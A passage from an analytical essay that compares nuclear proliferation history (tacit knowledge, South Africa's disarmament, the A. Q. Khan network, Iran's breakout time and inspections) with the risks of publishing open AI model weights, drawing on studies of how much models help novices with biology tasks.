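The record of later programmes is weaker evidence than it looks. The Soviet Union spent much of its four years producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain had less money, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. Livermore's designers had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos. Foreign programmes, however, all seem to have succeeded with their first test, which MacKenzie admits counts against a strong version of the argument. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, maintained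 that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, but he had an obvious interest in crediting his own scientists.

A shortage of plutonium does not explain why the Soviet team needed so many people to copy a working bomb when it already had a description of one. When Khariton named 70 people he wanted for the design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number.

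### A delay or a barrier?

MacKenzie and Spinardi anticipated several objections. A country that started again after a long break would know that a bomb was possible, so early failures would not discourage it. It could hire people with related skills from nuclear power stations and other military work. It might also settle for a cruder weapon than any established nuclear state would accept. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that someone willing to take shortcuts would succeed fairly quickly.

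The historian Michael Aaron Dennis accepts most of their history but draws a more modest conclusion from it in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He argues that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. He cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two. He thinks even this help hardly sped Pakistan up, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb. For Dennis, tacit knowledge matters in practice because other governments gain time while a programme's engineers are learning.

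He also observes that tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, so a new user now only has to learn to use the machine. This is a problem for the idea of uninvention, because equipment can preserve a skill after the people who had it retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi responded with the example of Iraq, which bought a great deal of specialised equipment in the 1980s but had still not built a bomb by 1991. Iraq lacked skilled staff, but it had also failed to produce enough fissile material, so the case does not settle how far equipment can replace skill.

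Sophisticated weapons probably depend on tacit knowledge more than crude ones do. According to a Foreign Policy in Focus summary of a 2010 paper by Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, some of the experts he interviewed thought that a new workforce that had never built or tested these weapons might barely be able to rebuild America's existing designs quickly and reliably. The Livermore experiment suggests that good physicists could still design a crude device from library sources, and the remaining delay would depend on material, manufacture and organisation. The bomb could therefore be only partly uninvented, because the world could lose its modern arsenals and the ability to restore them quickly, but not the ability to start again.

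### South Africa dismantles its bombs

Nautilus counts five countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since the Livermore experiment began. It leaves out South Africa, which built six weapons and is the only state to have dismantled an entire arsenal it made itself.

MacKenzie dates the start of South Africa's weapons development to 1971 and its first weapon to 1979. Foreign cooperation on nuclear power had made the country's engineers more competent, although it was not intended to help the weapons programme. The programme was relatively small and took some of the short cuts MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. It was covert, but they report that US intelligence could follow it in reasonable detail.

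F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ordered engineers to take the bombs apart. They melted down the uranium components, and South Africa kept the uranium. In July 1991 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk first told parliament about the bombs in March 1993, and by then officials had destroyed most of the programme's technical documents.

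Because South Africa's bombs no longer existed, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used the enrichment plant's operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced, and compared this with the amount South Africa declared. They also visited the weapons sites and questioned people who had worked there. They concluded that the declaration was consistent with the records and found no sign that the government had kept a weapon or hidden material.

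Destroying the documents made it harder for a later government to rebuild the bomb, but it also deprived inspectors of evidence about what the programme had done. The inspectors could still do their job because the enrichment plant's records had survived and they could measure the uranium.

South Africa's engineers still remembered their work after the government shredded the records. If the government had changed its mind in 1993, it could have called many of them back, and they would have known which problems had been hard and how they had solved them. That option has become less useful every year, because most of the senior people must have retired or died by now and the rest have gone 35 years without practice on a bomb.

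Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, offers a way to judge how complete such a reversal is. He regards a nuclear weapons complex as a large system that people must continually maintain by funding programmes, training recruits, refurbishing warheads and persuading politicians that it is worthwhile. Disarmament becomes hard to reverse when this system disintegrates. Its parts are materials, such as uranium and buildings; competencies, including tacit knowledge; meanings, such as the belief that the weapons make a country safe or important; and institutions.

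Ritchie thinks no disarmament can be absolutely irreversible, because a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, would probably manage it. He therefore describes a spectrum of reversibility. At one end, a state has taken its bombs apart but kept the components and everything else. Near the other end, it has abandoned its weapons, all means of producing them, and perhaps parts of its civil nuclear industry. South Africa went far along this spectrum but did not reach the end. It broke up the weapons organisation, destroyed the documents and let the skills fade, and the governments elected after apartheid did not want the bomb back. But it still had its highly enriched uranium and its nuclear power industry, which would give a future programme a considerable head start.

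### A file needs no practice

Published weights need almost none of the upkeep that Ritchie describes. A copy on a disk will contain the same numbers in twenty years, and its owner can run it if suitable hardware and software are still available. The file would still work even if the company that trained the model closed, its engineers changed profession and the industry came to regard the release as a disgrace. The model would also still exist after MacKenzie and Spinardi's break of two generations, although the people who knew how to train it would be gone.

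People can also get better results from a released model without changing its weights, by improving its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in stages. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best models in a basic scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built around models. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate on a standard programming test by almost 40%. Unlike a team of weapons designers, a model loses no ability when it goes unused, and it may be more capable when someone returns to it with better tools.

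How much this matters depends on how much of the necessary skill a model can provide. "Tacit knowledge" covers both what nobody has bothered to write down in one place and what nobody can write down, such as how hard to press. A model can help with the first kind because it can assemble hints scattered across thousands of texts. It can also respond to a particular mistake, which a textbook cannot. The physicists in the Livermore experiment had similar help from designers who answered their written questions. Those designers were experts with access to secret data, while a model's answer may be wrong. But the physicists had to wait for replies through an intermediary, while anyone with a private copy of a model can ask it a hundred questions in an afternoon.

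### Novices with and without a model

In written tests, models already give better advice than most specialists. AISI asked models and experts with doctorates or equivalent experience how to solve common problems in laboratory experiments. On the biology questions, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models first overtook experts on questions that included photographs of the work. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. The odds of a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet.

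*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a broader comparison in which novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer. Those with access to models answered over 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. On one test of practical virology knowledge, the average scores were about 28% with models and 5% without.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether AI models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were switched off. For eight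 weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that together resembled a virology project. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so, as did five of the 76 without. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where participants who had them succeeded more often and about six days sooner.

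| Task for novices | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology problems on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift*) | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
| Growing cells in a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |

The result surprised the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% would finish the core tasks without a model and 27% with one. In a 2026 post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers recalls that expectations were high because OpenAI's o3, one of the models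 in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from models, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants with models got further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes no benefit but makes a very large one unlikely.

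The participants' behaviour helps to explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, above any single model, presumably because videos show how to perform the physical steps. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not tell. By the eighth week, participants with models thought less of them than they had in the second, while the group without models had become more convinced that a model would have helped.

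The two sets of laboratory findings do not fully agree. AISI reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success at growing cells. Persistence may partly explain AISI's result, because a determined person asks more questions and also repeats the experiment more often. The trial avoids this problem by comparing people randomly assigned to work with or without a model, so it is the better evidence on whether access helps.

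The trial also left out some of the same things as the Livermore experiment. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real group would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks itself, probably in secret. This suggests the trial overstates what a novice could do alone, though it may understate how much a model would help someone who uses it well.

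The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old. Better models should make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back in the DNA task. Some of the difficulty also came from how participants used the models. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models had become good at interpreting them. People can learn to do that without a new model. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. On that estimate, models about as capable as those in the trial were free to download by the spring of 2026, and they will remain available while people learn to use them.

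### How an old model becomes less dangerous

The danger from a published model falls as people fix the software flaws it could exploit, and it can fall quickly. Suppose a model can break into computers through a flaw that a million machines share. If owners fix half of the remaining machines each month, 500,000 are still vulnerable after one month and about 16,000 after six. That is a 98% drop in targets, even though the model is as good at exploiting the flaw as before.

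The decline is rarely so regular, because some owners never install updates, and a hospital or factory may depend on equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports. A model that can find new flaws also stays dangerous longer than one that can only use known ones, since programmers keep making new mistakes in new software. But defenders can use newer models to find those mistakes, so an attacker with an old copy will increasingly be looking for flaws that defenders have already fixed.

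AISI uses "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders recognising a capability and malicious actors being able to use it in practice. Strong safeguards on the best hosted models can lengthen it. For a software flaw, a few months may be enough to write a patch and install it on most machines.

A few months help much less against a biological threat, because most people who are vulnerable to a disease this year will still be vulnerable next year unless they catch it or get vaccinated. Governments can store protective equipment, improve ventilation and prepare to make vaccines faster, but these measures take years and leave much of the vulnerability in place. Biological advice that is dangerous today may therefore stay dangerous for decades.

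An old model may even become more dangerous, because the other things an attacker needs can become easier to get. Laboratory work that once required exceptional manual skill now requires a machine and some training, as Dennis's example of PCR shows. Many of the novices in the 2025 trial had good advice but could not carry it out. If manufacturers automate more of that work, the same model's advice will be more useful to beginners.

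## The Khan network: what happened when centrifuge designs were copied

In the 1950s nuclear technology spread mainly because governments chose to share it. President Eisenhower announced the Atoms for Peace programme in December 1953, offering other countries help with civil nuclear work. The United States declassified a large body of research, including methods of reprocessing spent fuel, for a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955 attended by scientists from dozens of countries. A committee advising the US Secretary of State had warned in 1946 that much civil and military nuclear work was interchangeable. But American officials expected other countries to master the technology anyway, and hoped that sharing it would give Washington some say in how they used it.

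The programme passed on training as well as documents. Physics Today reports that five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and that at least one of them later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. India also benefited from training. Canada supplied it with a research reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor, and Indian engineers built a reprocessing plant using the method the Americans had published. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

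The main suppliers responded by restricting what they sold. Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, called on members to require inspections and a promise of peaceful use for certain exports, and to be cautious about selling enrichment or reprocessing plants at all. The guidelines could stop future sales but not withdraw the papers from 1955. Iraqi scientists later drew on a centrifuge report from 1960, according to Physics Today.

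### From Urenco to Libya

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up the Urenco consortium to enrich uranium for power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner in May 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, with his employers' consent but without clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Later that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate German centrifuge designs and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days.

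Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The contacts may have been as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan could order parts it could not yet make. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s it had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not retry him, partly because they could not recover the documents he had taken.

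In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many centrifuge parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services were watching his purchases but apparently missed that he had become an exporter. By 1995 he had reportedly sent Iran more than 2,000 parts, many surplus from an older model that Pakistan was replacing. He may also have offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap. North Korea probably received centrifuges and drawings in exchange for missile technology, though the details remain uncertain. Libya paid the most, reportedly over $100 million.

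Khan's network was a chain of middlemen and workshops, some of which did not know what they were making. A Malaysian company said it believed its parts were for the oil and gas industry. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the network drew on suppliers in 13 countries to fill Libya's orders.

This trade in parts also exposed the network. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, says that American and British intelligence knew about the Libyan shipments by 2000 and tracked one consignment from the factory. In October 2003 Western authorities intercepted the ship carrying it, the BBC China, with parts for 1,000 centrifuges aboard. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him. The seizure missed one container,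 which reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

### Counting drums and counting files

Khan's first copies were on paper, but by the end much of the network's information was electronic. The IAEA warned that this was "enabling easier use and dissemination". In 2004 Swiss authorities seized files from Friedrich Tinner, an engineer who had dealt with Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco. The files included centrifuge blueprints and a design for a compact nuclear weapon, apparently from Pakistan.

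Crail reports in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the Swiss cabinet decided in November 2007 to destroy the files so that terrorists could not obtain them. The IAEA supervised the destruction. A diplomat told Crail that a country trusted with so many bank accounts could surely guard a few CDs, and suspected that the real purpose was to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence.

Whatever the motive, the destruction was incomplete even within Switzerland. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, put the destroyed material at about 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. But the order was so secret that officials could not search the whole government for duplicates, and other governments and the IAEA already had some of the evidence. Enough copies reappeared for prosecutors to rebuild their case, and the Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012. Investigators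 had also reportedly found the weapon design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. At least one IAEA official doubted that the family had been the only holders of the design, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?*

Investigators could not rule out other surviving copies, because they had no total to check against. For Libya's uranium, they did. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) says that producers' records confirmed that Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate. Libya declared that it was holding this in 6,367 drums, and inspectors counted 6,367 in July 2004, so they would have noticed a missing drum. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds five copies still can't tell whether there is a sixth. Investigators had to rely largely on interviews with smugglers,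 who had reasons to lie, and Pakistan would not let the IAEA question Khan.

Even if each holder probably destroyed his copy, at least one may well have kept it. Albright and Rietz say the network had more than 50 key people. Suppose 50 people once had a file, and each had a 95% chance of having destroyed it. If their choices were independent, the chance that every copy was gone would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Probably far fewer people ever had the weapon design, which makes it more likely that every copy is gone, but any of them could have copied it again. For a model downloaded millions of times, the same calculation gives practically zero.

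### What Libya could not do with its purchases

Libya is the best-documented customer because it later opened its programme to inspectors. According to the IAEA's 2008 account, a foreign expert unconnected to Khan worked with Libyan technicians on centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that operated. Khan first offered his technology in January 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the people and resources. In 1991 it bought some designs and parts, but decided they were not worth the price. A UN embargo the next year left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai.

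Libya tried again in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It first completed a successful test of a single machine in October 2000. Enriching a useful amount of uranium takes many centrifuges connected together, and Libya had not finished installing any such group by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. It had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better model. Parts for these began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but the rotating parts never came.

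The network also supplied Libya with documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone there had worked on them, and concluded that the country lacked the capability to design or make weapon components. Nearly twenty years after Khan's first offer, Libya had enriched no uranium. Dennis, the historian, doubts that anyone in Libya could have used even a complete set of equipment, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for all the necessary skill.

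### Does help from abroad speed up a bomb?

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) finds that states that receive "sensitive" nuclear assistance are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Assistance counts as sensitive if a more advanced state helps another to design or build a weapon, supplies a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Twelve states received help of this kind. Between 1945 and 2000, they were about eight times as likely as other states to acquire a bomb in any given year, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. Among the 18 states that already had weapons programmes, those that received assistance were about four times as likely to do so as those that did not.

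Israel is his clearest case. In 1958 it had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and gave it a weapon design. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon.

The direction of Kroenig's result is more certain than its size. Only three of the recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan) acquired a bomb by 2000, and his standard error implies a 95% range from just over twice the risk to nearly thirty times. The other six states that armed in that period had no such help. Basic heavy industry mattered even more than assistance, multiplying the risk by about thirty. Suppliers may have preferred to help countries that were already capable and determined. Kroenig reduces this problem by matching recipients with similar states that got no help, which makes the effect larger, but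 he can match states only on characteristics he can measure.

Fuhrmann makes a similar argument about ordinary civil cooperation. Using agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that countries receiving civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. Nicholas Miller disagrees in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, arguing that a power programme draws foreign attention to any secret weapons work and gives a government more to lose from sanctions. *Supply to Deny* adds that nuclear supply has supported nonproliferation. A supplier can, for instance, demand inspections in return for fuel, though it keeps that leverage only while it still has something to withhold.

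R. Scott Kemp, a former science adviser at the US State Department, thinks that denying countries help with centrifuges achieves less and less because fewer of them need it. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls can restrict. He draws on the history of about twenty national programmes and on once-secret American and British studies. His team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries (MIT News, *3 Questions*). By his count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources (Nextgov, *Expert*, 2014). The technology stayed the same while ordinary engineering improved, so the technical barrier had largely disappeared by the end of the 1980s. Kemp would therefore put more effort into addressing the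 reasons states want a bomb.

Kemp's sample may make the task look easier than it is, because it covers only countries that chose to try, including rich industrial ones such as Italy and Sweden. A country that has built a basic centrifuge also still has much to do before it has a working plant, and more before it has a weapon. Kemp accepts that Libya's own institutions, and possibly Iraq's, held their programmes back.

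The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks this is the main explanation. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he argues that the common fear of Iran and North Korea setting off runaway proliferation is exaggerated, because many of the governments that want a bomb manage their scientists too badly to build one. By his count, successful programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and later ones about seventeen, although the later ones had more published science to draw on. He blames the slowdown on rulers who interfere in technical work, but it also coincides with the suppliers' controls and wider inspections, which probably account for part of it.

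Montgomery argues that Khan's network slowed proliferation. Khan stole a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and his copy was incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue it. Kemp estimates that Pakistan needed six years, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves needed an average of two. Iran recognised that the design was poor but could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009. North Korea chose a better model and was probably making its own parts by 2009, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium. Because Khan's customers used similar parts, discovering the network also exposed their programmes.

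This argument is convincing about Pakistan's lost time but less so about Libya. The two-year average comes from countries that succeeded alone, and Libya had already spent about a decade failing to build a centrifuge without Khan, so he can hardly have slowed its programme.

Differences in the kind of help given explain much of the disagreement between Kroenig and Montgomery. In Kroenig's successful cases, governments sent people as well as equipment. France trained Israeli scientists, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working. Khan's customers got some training but mostly bought parts and drawings, and they had too few engineers to make good use of them. Assistance seems to work when it brings experienced people to a competent organisation, while designs and parts alone have a much poorer record.

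### A centrifuge design and a finished model

Libya took about three years to successfully test one of its ready-assembled centrifuges, and it could not run a plant without understanding centrifuges. By contrast, anyone with adequate hardware can load a published model's weights into free software, often within a day, and use the model without understanding how its developer made it.

| Recipient | What it obtained | What it still lacked |
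|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, end of 1975 | Incomplete designs and a list of suppliers | Working centrifuges, a plant and a weapon |
| Iran, 1995 | Centrifuge parts and probably drawings | Reliable centrifuges and a working plant |
| North Korea, around 2000 | Probably sample centrifuges and drawings | Its own production of parts and a working plant |
| Libya, 2003 | Designs, many parts, some uranium and weapon documents | Rotating parts for its main order, a working plant and skilled engineers |
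| Someone who downloads a model | A finished model | Adequate hardware, then whatever else the intended harm requires |

Montgomery expects AI to follow the nuclear pattern, in which a technology spreads easily but its new owners struggle to use it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply that AI is already in general commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to work with it, and that it may replace some of the tacit knowledge that new programmes lack. They are surely right that running a model is easy. But the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had working models and still mostly failed, which supports Montgomery where the harm requires physical work. His argument is weaker for harm done entirely on computers, because the model can carry out more of the remaining steps itself.

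The other half of Montgomery's argument, that buyers expose themselves to detection, hardly applies to downloaded weights, which do not pass through a port as centrifuge parts do. Buying a large server may leave a record, and chip export rules depend on such records, but thousands of ordinary businesses buy the same servers.

In January 2004 the United States removed all of Libya's centrifuge parts. Nobody could remove every copy of the network's design files, yet in the more than twenty years since, only North Korea has tested a first bomb, and it used plutonium. Anyone with a surviving copy of the designs still needs factories and engineers to do harm with them. A surviving copy of an AI model needs hardware, and Kemp's point about a fixed technology in an improving world applies especially to it. If a published model needs a $400,000 server and the price of equivalent hardware halves every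 two years, the same file would run on a $25,000 machine after eight years.

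## Iran: inspections, breakout time and bombing

Iran began its enrichment programme with help from the Khan network. Since then, other governments have used inspections, a negotiated limit on enrichment, and air strikes to try to keep it from building a bomb. All three rely on uranium and centrifuges being physical things in particular places.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service, a government has to declare its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials, along with the related facilities. To check this declaration, inspectors take the amount a plant held at the last count, add what it has received or produced, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they can weigh and measure. If a plant had 500 kilograms, received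 200 and shipped 300, they should find 400.

Small differences, like the 3.2 kilograms in Japan's accounts for 2025, are normal, but they matter more at large plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kilograms, which the IAEA counts as enough for a first bomb.

Inspectors seal containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. They also review the plant's operating records. If the seals are intact and the recordings complete, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Allison and Herzog put the IAEA's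 target at roughly a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion.

These checks cover only what a government declares. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run an extensive secret programme that they had largely missed, and North Korea soon gave them more reason to doubt that declarations were complete. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access in states that agree to it. Secret enrichment and reprocessing plants can also be detected because they either release traces that instruments can pick up or need large buildings that satellites can photograph. Governments often share such intelligence with the IAEA.

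### The breakout calculation

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The basic calculation is:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed for one bomb ÷ work the centrifuges can do per month

The work still needed depends on how enriched a state's uranium already is. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 20% enrichment it contains four, and at 90% it contains one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. Most of the unwanted atoms have therefore been removed by the time the uranium reaches 20%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that about 90% of the total work is done by then.

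Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran was running more than 10,000 first-generation centrifuges. It had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment, and a much larger stock enriched to lower levels. Its estimated breakout time was two to three months. The 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 of those centrifuges for ten years, and to keeping no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67% for fifteen. The estimated breakout time rose to about 12 months.

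Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the breakout time, to between four and six months. The smaller stock has to account for the remaining two- to threefold increase. About two-thirds of the gas's weight is uranium, so the permitted 300 kilograms contained roughly 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235. A bomb requires 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Even if Iran had wasted nothing, its stock would have supplied only a third of that, and it would have had to enrich natural uranium to get the rest.

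A year was long enough for inspectors to notice a breakout and for governments to respond. But the one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, a route the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls "sneak-out". To address this, the agreement gave inspectors wider rights, including timely visits to undeclared sites, but the breakout estimate could not measure how well those rights worked.

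Analysts also have to guess how many centrifuges would fail, how quickly engineers could rearrange them, and how much uranium they would waste. State Department officials described breakout time as a useful way of setting negotiating goals. They had good reason to limit their claim, because a single untested bomb would have limited military use, and a state that wanted several would need more material and time.

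### After the United States left the agreement

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. The following year Iran began to exceed the limits in small, announced steps, apparently to gain relief from renewed American sanctions. In February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring that the agreement required, leaving inspectors with only the access that Iran's ordinary inspection agreement gave them.

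| Date | Centrifuges and uranium gas | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | More than 10,000 first-generation machines; about 200 kg at 20%, plus a larger stock at lower levels | 2–3 months |
| Under the 2015 limits | 5,060 first-generation machines; at most 300 kg at 3.67% | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | More than 6,100 first-generation and several hundred advanced machines; 1,088 kg at 2–4.5% | 3–6 months |
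| May 2025 | More advanced machines; a large stock at up to 60% | Probably under a week |

The decline in breakout time made inspections less useful as a warning. If a state needs less than a week to make the material for a bomb and inspectors verify its stock once a month, it could in principle finish making the material between two visits. The decline did not show that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and as late as 2025, US intelligence publicly judged that it was not building one.

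### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing on the morning of the planned visit, and the United States joined the attack during the 12-day war that followed. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors have still not seen the new plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

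Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. By November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones. That month the agency's board called on Iran to report "without delay" on its uranium and the damaged sites (Iran International, *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says*, 2025). On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*).

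The next day the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This second war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The extent of the damage from the two wars is still unclear. *How the MOU's Nuclear Status Quo Negates a Good Iran Deal*, from JINSA, an American think tank that favours close security ties with Israel, presumes that the declared enrichment plants no longer work. It also points to a deeply buried site, Pickaxe Mountain, which may be for enrichment. Inspectors have never visited it, and satellite images showed more construction there between the wars.

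The largest uncertainty is the current state of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for up to 10 bombs if enriched further. The agency cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount was in the Isfahan tunnels. The same month, Iran's foreign minister said that the uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it.

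A preliminary agreement between Washington and Tehran in June 2026 called for Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its uranium stock, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran would dilute the uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but only if the two sides reached a final agreement after a 60-day negotiating period, which they could extend (Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU*).

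Inspectors have gained little access since. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, ruled out visits to the bombed sites until there was an approved procedure for wartime inspections, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The IAEA's only inspection in the quarter before its November board meeting was at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran told the IAEA that month that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In December Eslami said there were no IAEA inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)).

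The strikes probably made Iran's path to a bomb much longer, because they removed its known means of enriching uranium. But its most highly enriched uranium needs little further enrichment, so even a small hidden plant would matter, and outsiders can no longer check whether one exists. Current estimates of breakout time are therefore less reliable than those made before June 2025.

### Does the knowledge survive?

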